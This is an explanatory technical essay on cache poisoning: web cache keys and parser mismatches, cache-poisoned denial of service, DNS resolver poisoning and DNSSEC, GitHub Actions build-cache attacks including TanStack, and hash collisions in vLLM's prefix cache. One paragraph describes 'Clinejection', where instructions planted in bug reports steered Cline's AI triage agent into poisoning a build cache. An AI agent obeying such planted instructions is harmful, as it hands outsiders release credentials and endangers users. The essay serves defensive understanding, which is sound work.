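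The smallest edit, made by several content-delivery networks, was to drop the port number from the key. This number can follow the host name and selects a service on the server. One site redirected visitors from its home page to its English version and copied the host name, port included, into the redirect. Kettle requested the home page with a port on which nothing was running. The cache stored the redirect under the ordinary key, so anyone who later asked for the home page would have been sent to the dead port and failed to connect. Fastly, one of the affected networks, fixed this, but Cloudflare declined to.

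The most common edit to the key was to remove the whole query string, the part of an address after the question mark. Kettle found that every page of an online newspaper copied its query string into the text without neutralising it. This is one of the best-known mistakes in web programming, and on a site that pays for bug reports someone would normally find it within minutes. The cache had hidden it, because a tester who added a suspicious parameter got back the stored page, with no trace of the parameter, and concluded that the page was static. Removing the query string from the key also made the flaw much more dangerous, because a script in the query string did not change the key and so the cache served the altered page to every reader.

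Normalisation caused the strangest of these cases. Web addresses can represent any character as a percent sign followed by a code. NGINX, a popular web server that also works as a cache, decoded these characters when it computed its key but forwarded the address in its original form. Mozilla used NGINX in front of the server that tells Firefox where to download updates. Kettle saw that if an update request had its question mark encoded, that server would treat the request as a path with no parameters and answer with a redirect to Mozilla's home page. NGINX would have stored the redirect under the same key as genuine update requests, which would have stopped Firefox from updating worldwide. Mozilla's key setting was an ordinary one, close to NGINX's default.

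Normalisation also revives attacks that browsers otherwise block. Modern browsers encode quotation marks and angle brackets in an address before sending it, so a page that copies its address into its text contains only harmless codes. An attacker can use another program to send the raw characters. If the cache decodes addresses for its key, the attacker's raw request and the victim's encoded one share an entry, and the victim's browser receives the page with the raw characters in it.

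The fourth kind of edit joins the parts of the key without marking where each part ends. Akamai's key joined the query string and the Origin header with a pair of underscores, but a visitor could also put underscores and a copy of the header's text into the address. An attacker could therefore send a request with a harmful Origin header, then give a victim an ordinary link that produced the same key. Kettle suspected the same problem at Cloudflare after reading its documentation, but the attempted attack failed. Cloudflare's security team replied that the documentation was wrong but that collisions were possible in theory, and later fixed the key by escaping the separators. Escaping means rewriting any separator that occurs inside a part so that the cache cannot mistake it for a real one. It solves the joining problem but has no effect on the other three edits.

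### One request, two parsers

In all these cases the cache altered the request by design. The cache and the origin can also interpret a request differently by accident, when they use different rules to split it into parts.

Suppose the railway site runs on Ruby on Rails, a web framework, and its timetable takes a parameter for the station. Its cache ignores `utm_content`, a parameter that advertisers add to track clicks. Carla requests the timetable with this query string:

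`station=Bern&utm_content=x;station=Basel`

| | Separators between parameters | Parameters found | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | & | station = Bern; utm_content = "x;station=Basel" | Drops utm_content and computes the key for Bern |
| Rails | & and ; | station = Bern; utm_content = x; station = Basel | Uses the last station and builds the page for Basel |

The cache stores Basel's timetable under Bern's key, although neither program has malfunctioned. In the 1990s the HTML 4 specification recommended that servers accept semicolons as well as ampersands between parameters, and Rails still did so in 2020. The cache's rule recognised only the ampersand, which browsers use. Kettle demonstrated the technique with a parameter that the application copied into a script, which gave the attacker control of the code that visitors ran.

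Two programs can also read parameters from different places in the same request. A GET request, which a browser sends to fetch a page, normally has no body, the part that holds data such as a filled-in form. HTTP does not prevent a client from attaching one, though, and some frameworks read parameters from it. Caches generally leave the body out of the key. Kettle calls such requests "fat GETs" and used one on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The address was for the form to report one user for abuse, while the body named another user. If GitHub's cache had served the result to the public, people trying to report the first user would have reported the second. GitHub paid $10,000 for the discovery. Cloudflare's systems also forwarded fat GETs, but the company responded mainly by adding a warning to its documentation that developers should not trust the body of a GET request.

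Chen, Jiang and colleagues found programs that interpreted the same request as being for different sites. HTTP allows a client to give the host name both in the first line and in the Host header. If the two names differ, one program may use the first and the next program the second. In their demonstration, a request passed from Akamai through Squid, an open-source proxy, on its way to the origin. Akamai and Squid used different host names, so Akamai's cache stored the wrong site's content. Akamai fixed the problem after their report. Encryption did not prevent the attack, because a content-delivery network has to decrypt a request before it can look it up in its cache.

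In request smuggling, the proxy and the origin server read the same request as ending in different places. A proxy usually sends many visitors' requests to the origin one after another over a single connection. HTTP/1.1 can indicate the length of a request's body with the Content-Length header, which gives the number of bytes, or with the Transfer-Encoding header, which announces that the body comes in chunks, each with its own length. If an attacker sends both headers and the proxy follows one while the origin follows the other, the origin treats some bytes at the end of the attacker's request as the start of a new one. The origin answers this extra request, and the proxy can match that answer to the next request in the queue. If the proxy is a cache, it may store the answer under the wrong address.

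Under the 2014 standard for HTTP/1.1 message syntax, a request should not carry both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers, and Transfer-Encoding takes priority if it does. But *Security Implications of Web Caching*, a doctoral thesis (Golinelli, 2026), reports that some servers don't support Transfer-Encoding and that attackers can disguise the header so that others overlook it. The HTTP caching standard's short passage on poisoning names differences in message parsing as a common route of attack and refers readers to these length rules. It has no comparable rule for semicolons in query strings, since the application decides what a query string means.

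Kettle's main advice from 2020 is to rewrite the request and never the cache key. In the earlier notation, if the cache forwards g(r) rather than r, the origin's answer is f(g(r)), so two requests with g(r₁) = g(r₂) get the same answer, as the cache assumes. In the railway example, the cache would delete `utm_content` and its hidden station from the request. Rails would never receive the word Basel, and the hit ratio would stay the same.

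The rule does not protect against anything that remains in the forwarded request but not in the key, such as an unnoticed header. A second proxy further along may also interpret the rewritten request differently, as Squid did behind Akamai. Using the same parser in the cache and the origin would remove the disagreement, but a website's owner rarely controls both, because the cache typically belongs to a content-delivery network and the origin may be a mixture of frameworks. The practical substitute is to reject ambiguous requests, such as those with two host names or two lengths, though this may block some harmless but badly written software.

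None of this applies to caches inside the application, which often store fragments of pages, such as a menu or a list of links, with hardly any key. Kettle tested Adobe's blog with a cache buster in the address, which should have kept the test away from real visitors. But the blog used an internal cache, and the test poisoned every page of the blog, including the home page, where all the links now led to Kettle's domain. Unable to undo the change, Kettle switched off the server at that domain and contacted Adobe, which repaired the site in under 20 minutes.

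### Poisoning a page with an error

An attacker who cannot put harmful content into a page may still be able to block access to it. In *Your Cache Has Fallen*, Nguyen, Lo Iacono and Federrath (2019) described an attack they called cache-poisoned denial of service. The attacker requests an ordinary page, but the request contains a defect that the cache ignores and the origin rejects. The origin returns an error message, which the cache stores under the page's normal key and serves to other users who request the page.

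Three kinds of header can make a request pass through a cache and fail at the server behind it. The first is a header that is too long for the server. According to Vlad (2020), Amazon's CloudFront network accepted 20,480 bytes of headers and the Apache web server accepted 8,192, so a request with 10,000 bytes of headers passed through CloudFront and failed at Apache. The second is a header that contains a control character, such as a line break. The third is a header that some applications accept as a replacement for the request's method. The cache handles a normal GET, while the application tries to carry out a different operation, which the page does not support.

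The first two defects exploit a safety feature. The origin correctly refuses an oversized or malformed request, and the harm comes entirely from the cache serving that refusal to everyone else. No visitor's data is at risk, and scanning the stored page for malicious code would find nothing.

The attack also takes little traffic. An ordinary denial-of-service attacker has to keep sending enough traffic to overwhelm the target, but here a single request blocks the page until the cached entry expires. If the railway's timetable has a lifetime of ten minutes, 144 well-timed requests a day would keep it offline for everyone who uses that cache. At the busiest times, each of those requests would block 10,000 people.

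Security specialists disagreed at first about how much this mattered. In PortSwigger's *Responsible denial of service with web cache poisoning*, Kettle recalls that when Nguyen and Lo Iacono asked for advice on their research, they received some technical help and a polite suggestion to study something else. Yet Kettle had just received $2,500 for reporting a flaw of this type, in which a header called X-Forwarded-Port put an invalid port into a redirect. Companies paid between nothing and $10,000 for other reports of single-request outages. Cloudflare (2019) told most of its customers that they did not need to act on the newly published attacks, but recommended configuration changes for those running unpatched versions of Microsoft's web server with request filtering turned on.

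Not caching errors is only a partial fix, and it means the origin must handle repeated requests for things that don't exist, which operators often avoid by caching "not found" pages. Cloudflare refused to cache responses with an error status, but Kettle still took down one route to its login page. The address cloudflare.com/login redirected visitors to /login/ and copied the query string into the redirect, but the cache's key left the query string out. Kettle sent a request whose address was exactly as long as the server allowed, and the redirect added a final slash, which made the new address one character too long. The cache stored the redirect because it was a valid response, and every later visitor who followed it got an error.

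Cloudflare then stopped caching redirects that repeated the query string. Kettle evaded that rule by encoding one letter, so that the text in the redirect no longer matched the request. Cloudflare closed this gap too, but the rule would fail again on any server that altered the query string in some other way before putting it in the redirect.

Another variant involves no server error. Browsers prevent a script on one site from reading data on another unless the second site gives permission by naming the first in a response header. Many servers decide which site to name by checking the request's Origin header, and many check it badly. For example, a server might accept any name that ends with a trusted one, so that "attackervictim.com" passes for "victim.com". If the cache key leaves out Origin, an attacker can send such a name and get the response stored with permission for the wrong site.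 The stored content is intact, but when a legitimate partner site requests it, the visitor's browser blocks the data because the header names the wrong site. Golinelli considers including Origin in the key a requirement, not merely good practice, for any site that shares data across sites.

### How many sites are vulnerable

The broadest measurement is *Internet's Invisible Enemy* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference CCS. It introduced an automatic way to detect cache poisoning and applied it to the top 1,000 sites in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites used in research. It found 172 vulnerable sites, about one in six. The highest-ranked sites have the largest security budgets, and Kettle had published the method and the tool six years earlier.

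Golinelli's own test gives a much lower figure because it looked for a single flaw, the Origin problem just described. Of the top 50,000 sites in Tranco's April 2023 list, Golinelli could test 39,067, checking the home page and any login page. Of these, 6,862 used the permission header, and 2,014 checked the Origin header badly in at least one way. On 45 sites, about one in 870 of those tested, the cache also left Origin out of the key, so an attacker could have blocked legitimate visitors. To avoid harming anyone, Golinelli added random parameters to every address so that only the test's own requests could match the altered entries. The test did not look for flaws on other pages or in other headers.

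Bug hunters' results suggest that cache poisoning usually causes outages. A report reposted by SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, quotes a researcher named Ladunca who found 70 cache-poisoning vulnerabilities and earned about $40,000 for them. Ladunca estimated that around 80% were denial of service through unkeyed headers. Some of the others let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The sample leans towards companies that pay for reports, and a bug hunter probably finds more of the flaws that are easiest to test for.

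Automated tests run from outside a site also miss some caches, because they generally rely on a response header that indicates a hit or a miss. Golinelli developed an alternative that sends two requests in a single packet, one for a page that the cache should already hold and one that has to go to the origin. If the page that should be cached consistently arrives earlier, there must be a cache. Golinelli tested 28,243 popular sites this way and found 1,627 (5.8%) with a cache that their headers did not reveal. Of those hidden caches, 1,020 stored pages whose content changed from one request to the next, but Golinelli had no access to the sites and could not tell how many owners intended this.

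## DNS and build caches: values accepted from the wrong writer

In the web attacks, the poisoned page came from the site's own origin, and the fault lay in the cache key. A DNS resolver rarely has that problem, because a domain name and record type identify the question almost completely. Its weakness is that it can accept a value from the wrong machine. The caches that software projects use to speed up automated builds have a similar weakness. Their keys are usually sound, but until June 2026 an outsider could get a false entry into some of them, and the project's own release job would then use it.

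### How a resolver recognises a reply

Suppose Ben's laptop asks for the address of www.rail.example, the railway's site, and the resolver has no stored answer. The resolver sends the question to one of the railway's name servers, the machines that hold the official records for the domain. The question normally travels as a single packet under UDP, a protocol that sets up no connection beforehand. A UDP packet includes a sender's address, but the sender can write any address there.

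*Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009), a proposed internet standard, lists four conditions for accepting a reply. The reply must repeat the question, carry the question's 16-bit identification number (ID), come from the address the resolver sent the question to, and arrive at the address and port the resolver sent it from. The resolver generally accepts the first reply that meets all four conditions and ignores any later one, so if a forged reply meets them first, the resolver ignores the genuine one.

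Carla can meet most of these conditions without seeing any of the resolver's traffic. She knows the question because she can ask it herself, or get a mail server that uses the resolver to look the name up. The addresses of the name servers are public, and most domains have only two or three. Many networks let her forge the sender's address. Man, Qian and colleagues, in *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded*, cite a 2019 measurement in which 30.5% of the internet's independently run networks did not block forged packets, and they rented a server that could send them for $50 a month. She still has to guess the port and the ID. Before 2008, most resolvers sent every question from the same port, often port 53, so an attacker had to guess only the ID, a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values.

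Carla has to guess before the genuine reply arrives, which usually takes about a tenth of a second. Hubert and van Mook give her chance of winning one such race as

RW / (NPI),

where R is the number of forged packets she sends per second, W the length of the race in seconds, N the number of name servers, P the number of ports the resolver uses and I the number of possible IDs. At 7,000 packets a second, a modest 4.5 megabits, she fits 700 guesses into one race. With one port and the average of 2.5 name servers, she wins about one race in 234.

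If she loses, the genuine record goes into the cache and she has to wait for it to expire. With a one-hour lifetime, she gets 24 races a day, which gives her a 10% chance of winning in the first day and about 50% within a week. Operators could therefore hope that a long lifetime would protect an important record.

### Kaminsky's endless supply of new names

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker does not have to wait. Carla asks the resolver for a name she has just made up, such as a random string in front of www.rail.example. The resolver cannot have an answer stored for that name, so it has to send a question. If she loses that race, she makes up another name and starts the next one immediately. Against a domain with a single name server, each race gives her about one chance in 94, so she needs some 65 races for an even chance of success. At a tenth of a second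 each, that takes less than seven seconds, the same figure Hubert and van Mook give.

Kaminsky's forged replies contained a referral, because a false address for a made-up name that nobody visits would be useless. DNS is a hierarchy, so a name server can legitimately answer that another server is responsible for part of the domain. Carla's reply names a server she runs as the one responsible for www.rail.example. Since about 1997 resolvers have generally ignored records about domains other than the one they asked about, but this referral is within that domain. Man and colleagues confirmed that such a referral takes effect even when the resolver already holds the genuine address. Once that address expires, the resolver sends its next question about www.rail.example to Carla's server.

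Besides sending users to a fake website, DNS poisoning could let an attacker obtain a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Companies that issue the certificates used for encrypted web connections often check that an applicant controls a domain by looking up the domain in DNS or sending it an email. An attacker who has poisoned the company's resolver could pass that check.

### Making the reply harder to guess

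Hubert and van Mook's main remedy was to make the port hard to guess as well as the ID. The resolver has to pick an unpredictable port for its questions from as large a range as practical, and an unpredictable ID from the full range. Ports below 1,024 may be unavailable, which leaves 64,512. Carla now has to guess both numbers in the same packet, out of 64,512 × 65,536 combinations, or about 4.2 billion. At 7,000 packets a second, the attack that took seven seconds now takes about 116 hours. To regain her earlier odds, she would need more than 285 gigabits a second.

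The real margin is often smaller. Linux by default uses only the 28,232 ports from 32,768 to 60,999, which gives about 1.9 billion combinations. Resolvers can add randomness by choosing among a domain's name servers at random, but this adds only about one bit, since the median domain has two. They can also randomise which letters in a question are capitals and check that the reply copies them, but some name servers don't handle this correctly, and only two of the 16 popular public resolvers that Man and colleagues tested did this by default.

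These measures protect the cache only as long as Carla can't find out the numbers some other way. Hubert and van Mook say that their measures do not stop anyone who can observe or alter the resolver's traffic. Later attackers found ways to learn the numbers without observing the traffic.

### Finding the port first

The 4.2 billion figure multiplies the number of possible ports by the number of possible IDs, which is right only if the attacker has to guess both at once. In 2020 Man and colleagues found an attack, now known as SAD DNS, that lets an attacker learn the port first and then try every ID. That cuts the work to at most 65,536 + 65,536 guesses, about 131,000.

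The attack exploited a limit on error messages. An operating system normally returns an error when a packet arrives at a closed port, but not when it arrives at a port waiting for a DNS reply. Linux limited these errors to 50 in a burst and about 1,000 a second across all recipients. The attacker sent test packets to 50 ports under forged source addresses, then sent one more from a real address to a port known to be closed. The attacker received an error for that last packet only if at least one of the 50 ports was open, because 50 closed ports would have used up the limit.

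A scan like this can take a minute, far longer than a genuine reply, so Man and colleagues also kept the name server from answering the resolver. Many name servers limit how often they answer any one address, to avoid being used in flooding attacks. The attacker uses up that limit by sending questions that appear to come from the resolver's address, and the resolver's own question goes unanswered.

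With permission, Man and colleagues used their own test domain to attack a working resolver that handled about 70 million queries a day. When the name server in the test dropped 80% of its replies, all 20 daytime attempts succeeded, in an average of 504 seconds. When it dropped 50%, only 9 of 20 succeeded within three hours. The researchers also estimated that over 34% of open resolvers were vulnerable. Most of the repair had to be made in operating systems. According to *SAD DNS*, a note from ISC, the non-profit that maintains the BIND resolver, the simplest remedy was to make the limit on errors unpredictable, and Linux's maintainers published a patch that did so.

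### Predicting both numbers

ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (October 2025) reports that an attacker could in some circumstances predict both the port and the ID that BIND would use next, leaving almost nothing to guess. BIND is the most widely used open-source resolver, and estimates from 2011 and 2016 put its share above 40%.

*DNS Cache Poisoning Like it's 2006*, by the flaw's discoverers, Ben-Simhon and Klein, explains how an attacker can use IDs to recover the state of the random number generator that BIND used. The generator holds 128 bits of internal state and updates them with every number it produces. The update is linear, meaning that each new bit is a sum of certain old bits, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Each known bit of a later state therefore gives one linear equation about the starting state. An ID is half of one output, and it reveals nine bits of the state behind it.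 Twenty IDs give 180 equations for 128 unknowns, which a computer solves in less than a millisecond.

An attacker can collect IDs by making the resolver look up names in a domain the attacker runs. A client without such a domain can instead predict the resolver's secrets from the order of the records in its answers. BIND also used the generator to shuffle these records, which spreads visitors across a site's servers. The order of a list of 23 or more records is enough to recover the number used to shuffle it, and five such lists are enough to recover the generator's state.

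In baseline tests on their own servers, Ben-Simhon and Klein poisoned the cache in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the version and the method, and four forged packets were usually enough. When the resolver was handling 10,000 other uncached queries a second, one method still worked more than 94% of the time, but another failed completely. The evidence from outside the laboratory is limited, since they tested their predictions on only four public resolvers and sent no forged replies. They predicted both numbers correctly on three of the four.

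| Situation | What the attacker has to guess | Combinations to try |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed port | The ID | 65,536 |
| Random port and ID | Both in the same packet | About 4.2 billion |
| SAD DNS | The port, then the ID | Up to about 131,000 |
| BIND's weak generator | Which of the next few outputs applies | Usually four or fewer |

Hubert and van Mook had warned of this in 2009. They asked for a generator whose output "cannot be predicted no matter how many successive values are witnessed". BIND's generator had the large range of numbers they required, but its output was predictable. ISC replaced it with a cryptographically secure one on 22 October 2025.

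ISC disclosed a second flaw the same day. According to its *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025), BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from an answer. *BIND 9 Resolver Enables Cache Poisoning Via Unsolicited Answers* (2025), an advisory from the internet-scanning company Censys, explains that BIND could store records nobody had requested. More randomness would not fix this, because the problem is what the resolver keeps after accepting a reply. ISC rated both flaws 8.6 out of 10 for severity and knew of no attacks using either.

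### Signing the records

With DNSSEC, the security extensions to DNS, the owner of a domain instead signs its records with a private key that only the owner holds, and the resolver checks the signature with the matching public key. The resolver also has to confirm that this public key is the railway's, so the domain above the railway's, here .example, publishes a signed fingerprint of the key, called a DS record. The DNS root does the same for .example's key. The root has been signed since 2010, according to Verisign, the company that runs .com. Resolvers come with the root's public key installed, so they can check each key in turn from the root down to the railway's records.

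Suppose Carla attacks a resolver that makes these checks, and the railway has signed its domain. Even if she guesses the port and ID or reads them off the wire, and her reply arrives first, the resolver discards it because she can't produce a valid signature without the railway's private key. A forged referral also fails, because nothing in the chain authenticates her server's key. Signing is stronger than making replies hard to guess because the check no longer depends on how the record arrived. A *signed value* includes its proof, so another cache can check it again later.

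A signature proves only that the owner published the record. If the railway signs a wrong address by mistake, every resolver accepts it. Signatures also have an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can replay a genuine but outdated record.

DNS cookies are a lighter alternative. The resolver puts a secret value into its question, and a name server that supports cookies copies it into the reply. But Ben-Simhon and Klein cite a measurement in which only about 20% of the 10,000 most popular domains supported them. BIND also discarded its record that a server supported cookies, after 60 seconds in newer versions, and then briefly accepted replies without one. Ben-Simhon and Klein's attack succeeded in all ten trials once the record had expired. After SAD DNS, NLnet Labs, which makes the Unbound resolver, called DNSSEC "the only real protection" against this type of attack and described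 other fixes as patchwork.

### How much of DNS is signed

A lookup gets this protection only if the domain's owner signs and the resolver checks. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, puts checking at 36% and signed domains at 7% in 2025. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* points out that people often quote the 36% as the adoption rate, though it mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider has chosen.

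Popular domains are signed a little more often by some counts. Ben-Simhon and Klein report that 95% of the top 100 domains in one ranking are unsigned, compared with 82.4% of those ranked 101 to 1,000. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) finds that 10.36% of the queries reaching Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. For the rest, the resolver still has to rely on ports and IDs. Only 0.54% of queries were validated end to end, which also requires the user's own device or network to ask for DNSSEC data.

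DNSSEC adoption is growing slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, counted 795,410 more DS records at the end of February 2026 than in early October 2025, an increase equal to about half a percent of the 159.4 million domains under .com alone.

The main obstacle to signing seems to be upkeep. Owners have to replace their keys periodically, and the domain above them has to publish the new fingerprint at the right moment. If the fingerprint is wrong, every resolver that checks signatures rejects the site's genuine records, and its users can't reach the site until the stored fingerprint expires. Owners who sign therefore risk causing their own outages to guard against an attack that may never come. CircleID's sample of 905 domains fits this explanation. Government domains outside the US signing mandate had the highest share signed, at 33.8%, compared with 20.4% for the largest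 cloud companies, which surely have more engineers. Sports brands had the lowest, at 2.9%.

Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Czechia and Sweden, now update fingerprints automatically from signed instructions in the domain itself. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, must approve this for .com and other general endings. The technical guidelines for it came out in 2026.

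### Build caches and who may write to them

GitHub Actions is a GitHub service that runs automated jobs to test proposed changes to a software project, build the software and publish new releases. Most jobs begin by installing packages written by other people, so GitHub offers a cache that keeps the downloaded files for the next job. The project chooses the cache key, which usually includes a hash of the file that lists the exact package versions. If the list hasn't changed, the next job gets the stored files.

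This is a good key because the same list should always lead to the same files, but the cache does not check that the files stored under the key are the ones on the list. GitHub's documentation, *Dependency caching*, warns that a job restores the contents "as-is" and that developers should treat them as untrusted input. The cache's safety therefore depends on *write authority*, the rules about who may store an entry under a given key.

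GitHub separates cache entries by branch. Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and the default branch holds the official version. A job looks for its key among the entries of its own branch, then among those of the default branch. A job on a side branch can read the default branch's entries but cannot add to them. The same limits would normally apply to an outsider who proposes a change from a copy of the project.

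Some jobs, however, run in the context of the default branch even though an outsider started them. For example, the `pull_request_target` event triggers a job whenever anyone proposes a change. Projects use it for routine tasks such as labelling proposals. If the job also runs the proposed code, which is a known mistake, that code has access to the default branch's cache.

| Job | Who can start it | Publishing credentials | Default-branch cache before June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
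|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on a proposal, run by `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Usually none | Read and write | Read only |
| Release, run after a maintainer accepts a change | Maintainers | Yes | Read and write | Read and write |

*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) described how to exploit this gap. While searching for risky jobs, its author had dismissed those with read-only permissions and no passwords as harmless. But the permissions maintainers saw in their settings did not cover the cache, so such a job could still flood it until GitHub evicted the genuine entries, then store poisoned ones in their place. A later release job would restore and run them. The post noted that everything was "working as intended".

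### The TanStack attack of May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker used its build cache to publish malicious software under its name. Lushbinary, a software company that retold TanStack's own account, gives the timeline. At 10:49 UTC the attacker opened a proposal to change TanStack Router, one of the libraries. A `pull_request_target` job ran the proposal's code, and at 11:29 the job saved a poisoned 1.1-gigabyte entry to the cache. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal, closed it and deleted its branch, so the project looked unchanged.

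The entry contained the package store that TanStack's jobs install from. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that the entry's key matched the one the release job would look up. That evening, about eight hours after the write, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change and the release job started. According to Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026), the job restored the cache and installed its packages from it. An option held the installer to the versions on the project's list, which was correct, but the stored files were the attacker's.

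TanStack's release job published with a short-lived identity token issued by GitHub, not a stored password. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts this token as proof of who is publishing. The malicious code read the token from the memory of the machine running the job. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the US government's record of the incident, states that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm between about 19:20 and 19:26. The attacker had not modified the release job's instructions.

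The packages carried valid provenance, a signed statement of where and how a package was built, and the statement was true because TanStack's real release job had built them. Signing the finished packages could not stop the attack because the poisoned files had entered the build before the signing step. The release job would have had to check the cached files before using them, or install everything afresh.

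The cache write was also hard to find afterwards because, according to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log did not record it. The attack also exposed companies that installed the packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* that the attack reached it the same day. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

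An outsider can sometimes poison a build cache without getting the project to run their proposed code. *Clinejection* describes a flaw of this kind in Cline, an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports and ran with broad permissions. Until February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions for the agent into a report, use the agent to poison the build cache, and reach the jobs that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker could have used those jobs' credentials to send malware to Cline's users.

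### Restricting the writer

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (26 June 2026) announced that jobs which outsiders can trigger may still read the default branch's cache but may no longer write to it. Projects that relied on such jobs to fill the cache need a separate job, started by a maintainer's action, to do it. GitHub could make this change centrally because it starts every job and can tell what triggered it. A DNS resolver can't tell who sent a packet, so DNS needs signatures to get the same assurance.

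A write rule is checked only when an entry is stored, so it doesn't protect a package or a language model's stored state from being altered later. A reader who checks signatures would detect the change, provided the attacker can't use the signing key. If the build cache in the TanStack attack had signed its entries with a key that every job could use, the outsider's job would have signed the poisoned entry.

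GitHub's rule also treats every job that a maintainer's action starts as trusted. If a maintainer accepts a change that brings in a malicious package, the resulting job can run the package's code with permission to write to the cache that the release job reads.

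## Exact prefix caches and colliding keys

GitHub protected its build cache by limiting who may write to it. A prefix cache can't do the same, because every prompt the model processes adds new blocks of KV state, so every customer writes to it. An exact prefix cache should still be safe. The service computes each stored value itself and reuses it only for a prompt that begins with identical tokens, so an attacker's entry should be harmless to other customers. This depends on the cache key matching only identical prefixes, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found several widely used programs whose keys did not guarantee that.

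### Why an exact match should be safe

The argument has four premises:

1. The model, the tokens so far and any attached inputs, such as pictures or adapters, determine the KV state. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one task or customer.)
2. The cache key records all of these.
3. Different inputs get different keys.
4. Nobody alters the stored state after it enters the cache.

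Suppose Carla's prompt has put a block of KV state into the cache, and Ben's prompt matches its key. Premises 2 and 3 imply that the two prompts agree in everything that affects the state. Ben's own request would therefore have produced the same state (premise 1), and that is the state he receives (premise 4). Carla can fill the cache with any text she likes, but her entries are used only for people who send the same text, and the only effect on them is a faster answer.

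No such argument applies to web or DNS caches, because a web cache's key can leave out an input that affects the response, and a DNS resolver has to accept its answers from another machine.

Premise 1 holds only up to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors may order their sums differently depending on what else they are computing, so the same prompt can produce slightly different KV state each time. vLLM's documentation calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch" that does not change the model's output, which is true except for these rounding differences. They can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally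 likely, but this also happens without a cache. An attacker who could influence the rounding would still be choosing among states that an honest run could have produced.

The key also may not record the user's text exactly. Some tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, replace every word containing an unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, so two different sentences can produce the same tokens. Wu, Ying and colleagues count this as a collision risk. It seems harmless in a prefix cache, because the model receives only the tokens and would treat the two sentences alike even without a cache.

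### How vLLM builds its keys

vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes a key for each:

keyᵢ = H(keyᵢ₋₁, tokens of block i, extras)

H is the hash function and keyᵢ₋₁ is the previous block's key. The extras are anything else that distinguishes the block, such as an adapter's identifier, an image's hash or a cache salt. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM supplies a starting value.

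Suppose the railway runs a chatbot whose system prompt is "You answer questions about trains and tickets politely". Ana asks when a train leaves, and Ben asks what it costs. If a block holds four tokens and every word is one token, the keys work like this:

| Block | Ana's prompt | Ben's prompt | What the key covers | Result for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You answer questions about | You answer questions about | Starting value and these tokens | Hit |
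| 2 | trains and tickets politely | trains and tickets politely | Key 1 and these tokens | Hit |
| 3 | When does it leave | What does it cost | Key 2 and these tokens | Miss |

Key 2 stands for the whole system prompt, although the hash function receives only four of its words directly. If Carla sends the same prompt with "rudely" in place of "politely", key 2 and every key after it change, even where the later words are the same.

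Each step in the chain takes little compute because it hashes a short input, however long the prompt is. But the earlier text enters each step only as a key. If Carla finds a different second block that gives the same key 2, then adding the same third block to either prompt gives the same key 3, and the cache treats the two prompts as identical.

The hash of a picture goes into the key of every block that contains the picture's placeholder tokens. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a question of eight tokens precedes a picture with 41 placeholders. Together they fill three blocks of 16 tokens, and all three keys include the picture's hash.

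### A hash anyone could compute in advance

For H, vLLM originally used Python's built-in `hash()` function. Python's designers made it for fast lookups within one program, where it only has to spread ordinary data evenly. Python protects text hashes against deliberate collisions with a random seed chosen each time a program starts. It does not do this for whole numbers, which vLLM uses to represent tokens.

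Only the starting value could therefore make one vLLM server's keys differ from another's. vLLM used `None`, Python's marker for "nothing". Up to Python 3.11, the hash of `None` came from its address in memory, which usually changed from run to run. Python 3.12 made the hash a constant so that programs would behave more reproducibly. Every vLLM server running on Python 3.12 therefore gave the same prompt the same keys, and an attacker could compute them on their own machine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), the official record of the flaw, covers all vLLM versions before 0.7.2.

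An attacker also needs a collision. Python's hash has 64 bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and hitting a particular one by chance would take about 585 years on average at a billion guesses a second. But the function is nearly as easy to run backwards as forwards, so an attacker can work forwards from the known start and backwards from the wanted key until the two searches reach the same value. This cuts the search to billions of steps.

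The attacker must also control enough tokens in the block for a match to exist. A typical vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so four freely chosen tokens allow 5 × 10²⁰ combinations, about 27 for every possible hash value. The attacker can use the other twelve tokens in the block for a message.

Accidental collisions are a much smaller worry. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's own security advisory in a public vulnerability database, gives a rate of one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with 300 tokens each. A rough calculation agrees. Each message has about 19 blocks, so the cache holds some 940,000 keys, and each new request compares about 19 keys with them. That makes about 18 million pairs of keys that could collide per request. With 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys, one collision is expected about every trillion requests.

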